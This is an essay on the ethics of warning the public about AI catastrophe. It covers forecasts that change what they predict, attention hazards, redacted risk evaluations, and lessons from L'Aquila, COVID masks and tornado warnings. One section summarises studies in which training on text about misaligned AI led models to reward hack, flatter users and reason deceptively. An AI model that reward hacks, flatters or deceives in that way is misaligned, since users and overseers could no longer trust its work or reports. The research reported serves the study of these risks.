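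Speech can be legal and still wrong. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that when someone freely and knowingly does harm, we normally treat him as its cause, not the people who influenced him. Suppose I truthfully tell a man that his neighbour has cheated him, and a week later he burns the neighbour's house down. We would normally say that he caused the fire and I didn't. But if he was already holding a can of petrol when he asked me where the neighbour lived, and I gave him the address, most people would hold me partly responsible, because I had good reason to expect the fire and what I told him helped him to start it.

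Publishing a risk estimate is much more like telling a man that he was cheated than telling him where the cheater lives. A researcher who says "10%" to the public doesn't know which of her listeners are dangerous, and the number doesn't help them find anyone's house. Her position would be very different if she posted an executive's address, or replied to a furious private message by saying that somebody ought to do something.

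A consequentialist will object that the attack is a foreseeable result of the warning, even though someone else commits it, and that the researcher should weigh it when deciding whether to speak. That seems right. She can't easily reply that she isn't responsible for other people's free choices, because any good her warning does also depends on them. If she takes some credit when legislators listen to her and pass a law, she can't say that an attack by another listener has nothing to do with her. She argued for the law and never for the attack, which matters a great deal to how much we should blame her but less to whether she should have spoken. That depends on how likely an attack was and what the warning could achieve.

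Another objection is that a warning of extinction invites violence even if the speaker never mentions it, because a listener who hears that a company might kill everyone may conclude that he is entitled to attack its staff. But that conclusion also requires him to believe that the attack would reduce the risk. Killing one chief executive would not stop his company, let alone its competitors, and it would make the public less willing to listen to anyone who shared the killer's fears. Even if it did reduce the risk slightly, most moral views would forbid murdering someone for such a gamble. A researcher who thinks all this should probably say so, since a frightened listener may not have worked it out for himself.

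A researcher who favours some kind of force must be more careful. In a 2023 article for *Time*, Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international ban on training the most powerful AI systems, and wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. He was asking states to enforce an agreement, as they sometimes do with agreements on nuclear weapons, and not asking readers to commit violence. Readers can still reasonably object to the proposal. It is also easy to quote without the part about governments, so anyone who makes such a proposal needs to say in the same sentence that only governments should use force.

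Accuracy makes a warning less inflammatory. Anyone who writes of "our impending extinction" is treating as certain something that Hubinger put at somewhat more than 10%. There is no evidence that executives intend to kill anyone, as the claim that they are murdering our children implies, but it may be true that they are taking a risk with other people's lives. A researcher who says only what she believes will say very little that sounds like a call to arms. If she exaggerates the danger to get attention, or describes people who disagree with her as killers, she is more responsible when someone acts on her words.

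If a researcher had to stay silent whenever a violent person might act on her words, anyone willing to throw a firebomb could decide what the public hears. The same rule would silence critics of abortion, critics of abortion bans, and epidemiologists who recommend vaccines, since some people have turned violent over each of these issues. But if she learns that a particular listener is planning an attack, she is in much the same position as Poddar's psychologist, and should tell the police and, if she can, the person in danger.

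## Whether warnings can make the catastrophe more likely

People may hear a forecast about their own behavior and respond to it, unlike an asteroid, whose path doesn't change when an astronomer publishes the odds of an impact. A warning about a dangerous technology could lead governments to control it or rivals to build it faster, and either response changes the risk the researcher was trying to describe.

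### Forecasts that change what they predict

In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton used a story about a bank to show how a prediction can cause the harm it describes. The bank is sound until a rumour spreads that it can't pay its depositors. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once, so the bank fails when they all come for their money. Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy, a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. He also noted the opposite, now usually called a self-defeating prophecy, which doesn't come true because people act on it.

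True reports can start bank runs too. In September 2007 the BBC reported that the British bank Northern Rock had asked the Bank of England for emergency support. Customers queued outside its branches the next morning, and the queues ended only after the government guaranteed their savings. The bank was already in serious trouble, but the report made it worse.

It might seem that a forecaster can never be right if her audience reacts to what she says. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that she often can, provided she allows for the reaction in advance. Suppose a researcher knows that if she publishes a forecast *f*, governments will take precautions, and the true risk of a catastrophe will be

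true risk = 0.20 − 0.5*f*

Suppose governments respond to a researcher's forecast, *f*, so that the risk of catastrophe becomes 0.20 − 0.5*f*. (The formula can hold only for forecasts up to 40%, since above that it gives a negative risk.) If she publishes nothing, *f* is zero and the risk is 20%. If she announces 20%, the risk falls to 10%, so her forecast is twice the actual risk. If she announces 10%, governments do less, and the risk is 15%. Her forecast is correct only if *f* = 0.20 − 0.5*f*, which makes *f* about 13.3%.

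Now suppose her warning encourages companies to race one another, so that

true risk = 0.05 + 0.8*f*

The risk is 5% if the researcher keeps quiet and 9% if she announces 5%. If she then corrects her forecast to 9%, the risk rises to 12.2%. The only forecast that would be correct once announced is 25%, five times the risk if she says nothing.

Grunberg and Modigliani's result depends on people's reactions changing gradually as the forecast changes. Suppose governments ignore any forecast below 10%, which leaves the risk at 15%, but act on any forecast of 10% or more and cut the risk to 2%. Every forecast below 10% is then too low and every other forecast is too high, so the researcher has no correct number to announce.

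### Which number honesty requires

In the first example, the researcher could make a case for saying either 20% or 13.3%. Her honest assessment takes no account of how others will react, which seems to favour 20%. But if she says "the risk is 20%" while expecting her announcement to halve it, she doesn't believe what her listeners will take her to mean. If she says 13.3%, she will be right, but governments will do less than if she had said 20%. The risk will be 13.3% instead of 10%, which means about 267 million more expected deaths with eight billion lives at stake.

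Making an accurate forecast does even more harm in the second example. Nobody should announce 25% just to be accurate, because the announcement raises the risk by 20 percentage points, which adds 1.6 billion expected deaths.

A researcher can avoid choosing between the two numbers by making a conditional forecast. If she says "I put the risk at 20% if nothing changes", she believes it at the time, and it remains true after governments act and the risk falls to 10%. She can also say how much she expects precautions to help. She can therefore give governments the warning that motivates them most without telling them anything false.

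Epidemiologists often make conditional forecasts. In September 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that Liberia and Sierra Leone could have up to 1.4 million cases of Ebola by late January without a stronger response or changes in people's behaviour. It also estimated that the epidemic would begin to end once about 70% of patients were in places where they were unlikely to infect others. West Africa ended up with about 28,600 reported cases. Because the forecast's condition didn't hold, the gap doesn't show whether the forecast was right. It also doesn't show that the forecast caused the response, which had already begun.

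A researcher who always makes her forecasts conditional on nothing changing is very hard to prove wrong, because something nearly always changes. She can also mislead people by choosing an unrealistic condition. Climate researchers and journalists often used "business as usual" for a scenario with extremely high emissions, and in 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued that this was misleading because the scenario had become increasingly implausible. If a researcher expects governments to take some precautions anyway, she should give her estimate for that case too.

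In the second example, a conditional forecast lets the researcher be honest but doesn't prevent the harm. She can truthfully say that the risk is 5% if companies continue at their present pace, but they may hear only that the technology is powerful and respond by speeding up. Whether she should speak therefore depends on how likely they are to speed up.

### Telling rivals where to look

Bostrom calls the danger of drawing attention to an idea that is already public an *attention hazard*. Someone who wants to do harm has many options, and experts who discuss the worst ones save him from having to search for them. At least one case is well documented. In a 1999 memo, which a journalist found on a computer he bought in Kabul, Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that al-Qaeda had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. Al-Qaeda then tried to make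 them, with little success.

Some critics think that warnings about AI have already had a much larger effect of this kind, by helping to create the companies now racing to build superintelligence. The best evidence is a February 2023 tweet in which Sam Altman said he thought Eliezer Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped the laboratory DeepMind get funding, and been "critical in the decision to start openai".

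Other facts fit this account. DeepMind's founders met one of their first investors, Peter Thiel, through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute organised. Elon Musk helped start OpenAI in 2015 partly because he feared what Google, which had bought DeepMind, might do with advanced AI. Several people who thought OpenAI was not careful enough later left it to found Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype engineer who took up AI risk after reading Yudkowsky, invested in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first large funding round.

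Altman was needling a critic, so he may have exaggerated, but he was in a good position to know why he started his own company. It is much harder to say what would have happened without the warnings. Google had its own team working on neural networks by 2011, and the success of those networks at recognising images in 2012 would have attracted money anyway. The warnings probably affected who founded the laboratories, and perhaps how soon, more than whether anyone would try to build such systems. Besides a probability of disaster, the founders had heard that AGI was possible, that it might arrive in their lifetimes, and that it mattered enormously who built it first.

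A warning creates the most attention hazard when few people know about the technology. In 2010 hardly any investors took AGI seriously, so persuading one of them that it was possible could make a real difference. By 2026 every AI company already knew, without hearing it from Hubinger, that AI might become very powerful. A biologist who has thought of a new kind of weapon has far more reason to worry about attracting attention than Hubinger did.

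Trying to hide a danger can also draw attention to it. Bostrom points out that an adversary who discovers an attempt to conceal an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a memoir by a former British intelligence officer, which he calls rather dull. It became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

### Whether talk of extinction sells the product

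Warnings could also speed up AI development by persuading investors and customers that the product is worth paying for. Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, made this argument in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), a month after Coxon resigned. He argued that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technologies in history, and that no technology could be more powerful than one that might cause extinction. If AI can wipe out civilisation, he wrote, "it can surely handle some work emails". He accepted that the risks could be real, but thought that warnings from Coxon, Amodei and others were part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not".

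Coxon anticipated the accusation in his original posts, writing "This is not a marketing stunt", and the Anthropic equity he gave up by leaving suggests that he meant it. But his sincerity doesn't answer Serazio's argument, which was about the effect of such warnings rather than the motive.

The evidence for that effect is weak. Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. His examples include commercials that encourage people to let AI organise their book clubs and write their children's fan letters. If fear of extinction sold AI to consumers, companies would presumably have tried it in their advertising.

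Investors may react differently because they care more about how powerful the technology will become, but they also care about regulation. Six days before Coxon resigned, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that both companies were trying to convince Wall Street that their businesses were sound while assuring governments that their models didn't pose unacceptable risks. OpenAI had just announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, and that only trusted testers would initially get its most powerful cybersecurity abilities. An investor could take that as good news about the product or as a sign that regulators were about to step in.

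Ball complains that AI companies imply their technology is so dangerous because it is the product of their special genius. A researcher can avoid adding to that impression by being as frank about what her field can't do as about what it might achieve. A claim like "It will be smarter than all of us" might attract investors, but Hubinger's admission that his company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence would be unlikely to.

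### Whether warnings teach AI to misbehave

A language model first learns to predict a huge collection of text, including novels, articles and forum posts about AI systems that deceive their makers. Its developers then train it to respond as an AI assistant. If the earlier text partly shapes how the model behaves in that role, people who predict that AI will misbehave could be making their prediction come true, as Merton's depositors did.

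In January 2025 Nathan Hu and colleagues at Anthropic tested part of this hypothesis. They trained models on invented documents about reward hacking, which is getting a high score in training by cheating instead of doing the task as intended. The documents discussed reward hacking but didn't demonstrate it. Models trained on documents that described AI as prone to reward hacking flattered users more and showed more deceptive reasoning. Further training of the kind companies normally use to make models helpful and harmless removed the worst of these effects.

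A year later Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models from scratch on varying amounts of text about AI. Adding more invented documents about misaligned AI made the models misbehave noticeably more, while adding more documents about AI behaving well cut their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but didn't eliminate them.

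These experiments are good evidence that the mechanism exists, at least in models as small as the ones tested. Tice and colleagues' models had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small compared with the leading systems. The experiments are much weaker evidence that researchers should keep quiet. Tice and colleagues deliberately increased the share of such documents in the training text, whereas a researcher who posts that she puts the risk at 10% adds one sentence to trillions of words. A detailed story about how an AI might lie to its developers is closer to what they used. Some researchers who write such stories include an identifying code so that companies can leave the document out of their training data.

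Companies also have a better remedy than asking their critics to be silent, because they choose what their models train on. The fall from 45% to 9% came from adding text about well-behaved AI. Adding such text is much easier than persuading thousands of novelists, journalists and researchers to stop writing about AI that behaves badly, and it leaves people free to discuss a danger they may need to act on.

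### Announcing a weakness without describing it

A warning is most dangerous when it contains something a rival or attacker can use. Researchers can often leave that part out and still publish their assessment, as Anthropic and OpenAI tried to do in December 2026.

On December 2, three US agencies announced that American AI companies had made discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now used to secure messages, payments and passwords. Three days later, the two companies explained in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public, but urged everyone to move sooner to post-quantum cryptography because it relies on different mathematics, chosen to withstand quantum computers. They had moved up their own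 switch, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027.

The companies withheld which algorithms were affected, their methods and exactly when they made the discoveries. They had consulted the government on "what to disclose and when". A bank can start replacing its old systems without these details. Attackers did learn from the announcement that there was something to find, and Bostrom notes that merely showing something is possible can encourage others to attempt it. But if the companies had said nothing, banks would have had no new reason to hurry.

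Researchers can be much more open when nobody is in danger. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described in detail two attacks that Claude helped to find, one on HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and the other on a simplified version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use.

Derek Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that in December neither the companies nor the government had said whether the discoveries merely weakened the affected standards or broke them completely. Without those details, people online speculated in increasingly dire terms, including that banks and large parts of the internet were days or weeks from being vulnerable. The official announcements didn't help. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI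 Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), the three agencies found no immediate and widespread threat, but one of them, the National Security Agency, issued its own notice the same day that called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Both could be true, since a threat can be significant without being immediate, but outsiders had no way to check.

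Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products, responded to the government's announcement the day before the companies issued their statement. Goldwasser (2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*) supported careful disclosure, particularly when people need time to work out what a discovery means and protect themselves. But she opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a handful of laboratories.

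The companies cited her in defence of continuing their research, but her argument also implies that secrecy has limited value. If another country's researchers can find the same weaknesses next year, withholding the details protects people only until then, and only if they use the time to replace their systems. She also credits open inquiry and independent review for much of cryptography's strength, and outsiders can't review findings they haven't seen. The case for withholding is therefore strong while people are switching to the new standards and much weaker afterwards. The companies gave no date for publishing the details they withheld.

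### Publishing a conclusion without the evidence

A bank that replaces an old system because of a warning loses little if the warning turns out to be exaggerated. Legislators considering restrictions on a whole industry need to know much more about why they should believe a warning. In November 2026, legislators received an important warning with much of the evidence missing.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. If AI makes AI research much faster, dangerous systems may arrive before anyone knows how to control them. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff conducted about fifteen interviews, reviewed internal data and took no payment from the company. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified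 tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast, and they guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is reasonable, because rivals might learn from the evidence how to speed up research with AI, and not just that it can be done. But a company also has commercial reasons to keep such information from its competitors, and outsiders can't tell how much of what Anthropic removed would have been dangerous to publish.

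METR had secured the right to say when Anthropic redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on it. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know where the gaps are. They still can't judge the redacted evidence, and METR said that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, took METR to have found no bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further, but regretted that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers who suspect that METR overlooked one can't check. People who believe the conclusion are relying on METR much as they rely on the IPCC for sea-level forecasts, except that rival experts can read the research the IPCC cites.

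METR (2026) had already concluded in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk. The next report, in August, had a public version and a private one. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company said in the public version that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which had read the private version, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible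 that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic's public statement matched its best guess, so it wasn't a lie, but it made the company sound surer than it was on a point that mattered to anyone deciding how urgently to act. The need to protect trade secrets doesn't explain the difference, because a competitor would learn no more about how to speed up its research from "probably a little under 2, but possibly more" than from "not yet by a factor of 2".

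## What understatement and false alarms do to trust

Anthropic had commercial reasons to sound reassuring about how fast its research was speeding up. Experts without commercial interests also understate dangers, often because they fear being judged for warning of something that never happens. Many also believe that being cautious about issuing warnings preserves public trust for a real emergency. Whether it does depends on how people react to false alarms and to reassurances that turn out to be wrong.

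### The fear of blame

*Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with a total of 5,342 people. In one, 397 Americans imagined being experts who saw a 5% chance of a dangerous new virus within three years. They could recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine, which would save millions of lives if the virus appeared and would be a waste if it didn't. Half knew that their names would be public, and the other half that they would stay anonymous. The anonymous group was more willing to warn, averaging 5.25 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.56 for the named group. The named group was also much more worried about blame (4.12 against 2.90).

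People were more nervous about warning of unlikely dangers than of likely ones. In another study, people imagined warning of a storm. Some were told that it had a 1% chance of killing 100 million people, and others that it had a 99% chance of killing one million. The expected deaths are about the same, but the people given the 1% chance were more willing to give up a quarter of a month's income to warn anonymously. In a further study, 500 AI researchers also worried more about being criticized for warning of an unlikely disaster than for warning of a likelier, smaller harm.

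All these people were making hypothetical choices, and even the named group in the virus study leaned towards warning. Their fear was still partly justified. People thought a warning less justifiable if the danger never materialised, even though the warner had known the same things in both cases, and judges and lawyers made the same mistake. But people trusted a warner more, and blamed her less, if she had said how unlikely the danger was. A researcher who says "5%" therefore protects her reputation better than one who says only that a disaster could happen.

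People were also more willing to warn if someone else had already done so, which may partly explain why Hubinger and others spoke up within hours of Coxon. Caviola and colleagues recommend systems that let experts warn anonymously. These would help protect experts from blame, but listeners couldn't check the warner's track record, and a warning from inside a team of six may not stay anonymous for long.

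An expert can lose standing just by taking an unpopular idea seriously. Price (2022), in *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, calls this a reputation trap: people outside it stay away for fear of falling in, and nobody listens to the people inside, whatever their evidence. He helped found Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk partly to lend the university's reputation to the study of dangers that sounded "a bit flakey". His maxim is "High stakes/low bar", meaning that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

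Price's own example, cold fusion, shows how hard the maxim is to apply. Cold fusion is the claim that nuclear fusion can happen near room temperature, and most physicists dismissed it after other laboratories failed to reproduce a famous 1989 experiment. In 2015 Price had high hopes for a reactor that an Italian engineer, Andrea Rossi, said he had built. Rossi's main backer later refused to pay him, and a 2017 demonstration left Price unimpressed. Google spent $10 million looking for cold fusion of the 1989 kind and found none, although Price still expected the wider field to become respectable. The $10 million was probably worth spending, since a new source of clean energy would be worth vastly more. But it takes much less evidence to justify investigating an idea than to justify believing it, and a researcher who warns of a neglected danger should make clear whether she is asking people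 to investigate it or to believe in it.

### Whether climate scientists understate

James Hansen came to think that his colleagues were too cautious, though many of them had found his 1988 testimony too confident. In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise*, Hansen (2007) described how a lawyer for car manufacturers challenged him during a court case to name one glaciologist who publicly agreed that the sea was likely to rise by more than a metre this century if emissions kept growing. He couldn't, although he had sensed deep concern among glaciologists in private conversations and emails. He also recalled that after John Mercer warned in 1978 that the West Antarctic ice sheet might disintegrate, the scientists who called Mercer alarmist seemed more authoritative and did better at getting research funding. Hansen himself lost a grant after publishing a paper on the likely effects of burning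 fossil fuels.

These are one man's recollections, and he admitted he couldn't prove his case. BioEd Online reported that his impatience with scientific caution had dismayed other scientists. His complaint closely resembles Coxon's about senior people at AI companies, and both are hard to check for the same reason.

Scientists' predictions are easier to check than their private fears. In *Climate change prediction*, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues reviewed studies that compared the IPCC's past projections with what happened. In 2001 the panel projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 mm a year, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 mm a year. Arctic summer sea ice also shrank faster than the models had simulated. The panel's temperature projections were more accurate, and its first report, in 1990, predicted too much warming. Brysse and colleagues concluded that scientists tend to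 err "on the side of least drama", demanding stronger evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a mild one because drama seems unscientific to them.

A few missed projections could have other causes, such as models that left out something important. Brysse and colleagues' interviews are more direct evidence. Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, told them that for many of the IPCC's scenarios, scientists' best guesses "were actually worse than those in the report". If he was right, the panel did not publish its members' honest assessments.

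Scientists had seen others criticized for raising false alarms. In February 1992 NASA warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The chemistry was sound, but the late winter was warmer than expected and no hole appeared. *The Washington Times* accused the agency of crying wolf, and a NASA spokesman said there would be no more press releases "until we have a complete story to tell". Severe ozone loss did occur in the Arctic in 2011. An agency that waits for the complete story will avoid embarrassment, but it may not warn people until the damage has started.

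Caution can also mislead people when nobody intends it to. In 2007 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 cm by the end of the century. The panel said it had left out any future speeding up of the ice sheets' flow because it couldn't model this reliably. Many journalists reported only that the forecast had come down. Hansen showed that if the ice sheets' contribution doubled every decade, the sea would rise by about five metres. He offered this as an illustration and said he couldn't prove the doubling time. In 2021 the panel gave a likely range of 63 to 101 cm if emissions are very high, and said it could not rule out a rise approaching two metres. The 2007 range now looks too low, and Hansen's illustrative figure looks too high by even more.

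*Is scientific reticence hindering climate understanding?* (Spratt, 2025), published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, took up Hansen's question again. On the other side, the Harvard researcher Alexis Berg answered a similar charge in Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence*, saying that climate scientists have made broadly consistent projections since at least the 1980s.

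There are plenty of overstatements too. The IPCC's 2007 report said that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The claim had no good source, and the panel withdrew it in 2010. *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021) describes a study by David Rode and Paul Fischbeck of Carnegie Mellon University, who collected 79 predictions of climate catastrophe made since 1970. The dates for 48 of them had already passed without the predicted catastrophe, and many of the forecasters had admitted no uncertainty. Rode and Fischbeck looked for extreme predictions, and some came from campaigners and public figures, so their collection can't show how often scientists exaggerate. Overall, the evidence suggests that scientists tend to understate risks when they write as a committee, and that exaggerations come mostly from individuals speaking to the public.

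### Why good forecasters look wrong

Suppose a researcher warns of ten independent dangers and gives each a 5% chance of happening in the next ten years. If all her estimates are right, the chance that none of the ten happens is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

So even for a perfect forecaster, probably none of the ten dangers she warns about will occur. The chance that exactly one occurs is about 32%, and people may then still remember her for the nine that didn't.

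Her decade without a disaster is weak evidence against her. If a critic gave each danger only a 1% chance and was right, the chance that none would happen was about 90%. A listener who first thought the two equally likely to be right should now favour the critic by three to two. If her estimates are right, the chance of seeing no disasters falls below 5% only after 59 such warnings. The record is even weaker evidence if the dangers are connected. In the extreme case, where either all ten happen or none does, her estimates imply a 95% chance that none does.

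Cranks benefit from the same arithmetic, since anyone can say "5%" about everything and never be refuted. Rode advises forecasters to show that they can get small predictions right before they expect anyone to believe their big ones. A researcher who gives extinction 5% could also publish forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do next year, or how often they will cheat in tests. A bad record on those would be a reason to discount her extinction estimate, though a good record wouldn't prove it right.

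*The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* suggests that when a catastrophe fails to arrive, listeners should ask what probability they would give it now, and whether that is high enough to justify precautions. People who worry about AI know that listeners rarely do this. *How much should the ideal person cry wolf?* suggests that some are afraid to mention real risks in case the whole movement loses its credibility before the next danger. Its author was often asked whether AI safety researchers had cried wolf about some earlier GPT model, couldn't recall a case, and regretted rushing to say so, as if a single mistaken warning would have been shameful. There was at least one partial case in 2019, when OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 for fear of misuse, then released it nine months later, having found no strong evidence of misuse.

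### Reassurance in L'Aquila

Small tremors had been shaking L'Aquila, in central Italy, for months when a stronger one (magnitude 4.1) struck on March 30, 2009. A laboratory technician who measured radon gas was predicting a major earthquake nearby. Seismologists had good reason to reject his method, but his predictions had frightened people. Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's civil protection department, called a meeting of experts in the city for the next day. Demichelis and Ongaro write in *Public understanding and scientific uncertainty* (2024) that he intended the meeting to reassure the population.

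A few hours before the meeting, Bertolaso's deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, recorded a television interview that aired after it. Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* quotes him as saying that "the scientific community tells me there is no danger" because the tremors were discharging energy. According to Times Higher Education's *Lessons from the L'Aquila earthquake*, he also accepted a journalist's suggestion that people should stop worrying and have a glass of wine. Live Science's *L'Aquila Earthquake Forces Geologists to Rethink Risk* reports that most experts think the claim about discharging energy is inaccurate.

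Early on April 6, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed more than 300 people. Two smaller shocks had come about three hours earlier, and some residents had gone to sleep in their cars, but many others stayed indoors. Prosecutors argued that 29 of those who died would have gone outside if the authorities had not reassured them.

In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six experts of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The trial was about whether they had assessed the risk properly and told the public about it, but many foreign journalists reported that Italy had convicted scientists for failing to predict an earthquake, which nobody knows how to do. In November 2014 an appeals court cleared the six experts and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, holding him responsible for 13 of the 29 deaths. A year later Italy's highest court confirmed the acquittals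 (INGV, *Verdict of the Supreme Court*) and upheld De Bernardinis's conviction (Physics Today, *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case*, 2015).

The difference between the two outcomes seems fair. In Physics World's *L'Aquila verdict quashed*, Lucy Jones of the US Geological Survey called the experts' analysis technically correct, and one expert had shown the meeting a map that put L'Aquila in the highest hazard category. But Jones also thought seismologists had to take responsibility for how people communicate their findings. The trial judge had criticised the experts for taking part uncritically in what he called a "media operation". Even if the experts said nothing false, the public heard a false reassurance in their name. An expert who learns that an official has misquoted her in this way has a strong reason to correct him in public, even if nobody asks her to.

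A series of tremors can raise the chance of a large earthquake as much as a thousandfold and still leave it low. For example, if the chance in an ordinary week were one in 200,000, it would rise to one in 200. Officials could honestly have given a figure like that, added that many old buildings would not survive a strong shock, and left people to decide what to do. Nobody would evacuate a city for a one in 200 chance, but a family might well spend a night in the car after a bad tremor. Jordan, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Operational Earthquake Forecasting*, recommended that governments decide in advance what probability should trigger each level of alert, so that nobody has to improvise while people are frightened.

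### Early advice on masks

On February 29, 2020, as COVID-19 was spreading, US Surgeon General Jerome Adams tweeted that people should stop buying masks. He said masks were "NOT effective" in protecting the general public, but that everyone would be at risk if health workers couldn't get them. Many readers noticed that these reasons conflicted. In March, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued in *The New York Times* that telling people masks were useless for the public but essential for doctors would make them distrust the authorities. On April 3, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) began recommending cloth masks for everyone.

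Officials had better reasons for changing their advice than their critics often admit. The evidence that masks protected the public was thin in February, and researchers were only beginning to learn how often people without symptoms spread the virus. But Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, acknowledged in June that fear of a shortage had also influenced the early advice. Officials could have said that masks might help, that nobody was sure how much, and that hospitals needed medical masks first. They would have been asking the public openly for a sacrifice, and the advice in April would have sounded much less like a reversal.

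It is harder to say how much the episode reduced trust. In polls by KFF, a health research organisation, the share of Americans who trusted the CDC for reliable information on the virus fell from 83% in April 2020 to 67% in September. By then people had many other reasons to trust the agency less, including a dispute about political interference in its work. The reversal also did not stop people from following the new advice. By August, 85% of Americans told the Pew Research Center that they wore a mask in shops all or most of the time. People still quote the February advice as proof that health officials lie, so it may have done the most harm to the credibility of later messages.

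### The swine flu that didn't spread

In February 1976 more than 200 army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey, caught a flu virus that resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic. Hardly anyone under 50 had antibodies to it. The next month David Sencer, the director of the CDC, proposed vaccinating the whole country, and President Gerald Ford agreed. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) recounts that the programme vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks. But the virus never spread beyond the base, and doctors began reporting cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis, among vaccinated people. The government stopped the programme in December. A *New York Times* opinion article called it a fiasco, and Sencer lost his job.

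Sencer and Millar, who ran the programme, still thought it right to act, because "it is better to err on the side of overreaction" when lives are at stake. That principle is sound for precautions that do little harm, like storing vaccine, but much less convincing for injecting healthy people, because a rare side effect will hurt somebody if enough people are vaccinated.

The warning was also less candid than it could have been. According to *Reflections*, the closing chapter of Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg's study for the government, almost everyone Sencer consulted told him that a pandemic was less likely than not. But he and the assistant secretary for health were proud of refusing to estimate the probability, even for the president. Ford knew only that a pandemic was a strong possibility of unknown probability. When no new cases appeared over the summer, he had no earlier figure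 to revise and so no obvious reason to change course.

Neustadt and Fineberg thought officials should have separated the urgent decision to make the vaccine from the decision to use it, and named in advance the event that would start vaccinations, such as a second outbreak. If Sencer had told the public that a pandemic was unlikely, that the government was preparing for one anyway, and that nobody would be vaccinated unless the virus reappeared, a quiet autumn would have looked like good luck. Similarly, a researcher who warns about AI and says which result would make her call for a halt will seem less foolish if that result never comes, and will find it harder to change her criterion later.

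### Whether people stop listening

American tornado warnings are the best place to look for a cry-wolf effect, because about three-quarters are false alarms and the rate varies from place to place. In 2009 Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more where the recent false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher. In 2015 Joseph Trainor and colleagues found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken shelter after a warning, although they had little idea how many false alarms there had been.

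Other results differ. JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and reported in 2019 that a county's false-alarm rate didn't predict whether residents took shelter. People who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter. Deaths are a better measure than self-reports, but places with many false alarms may differ in other ways, such as how well local forecasters can see a storm. False alarms probably do some harm, but probably less than officials fear.

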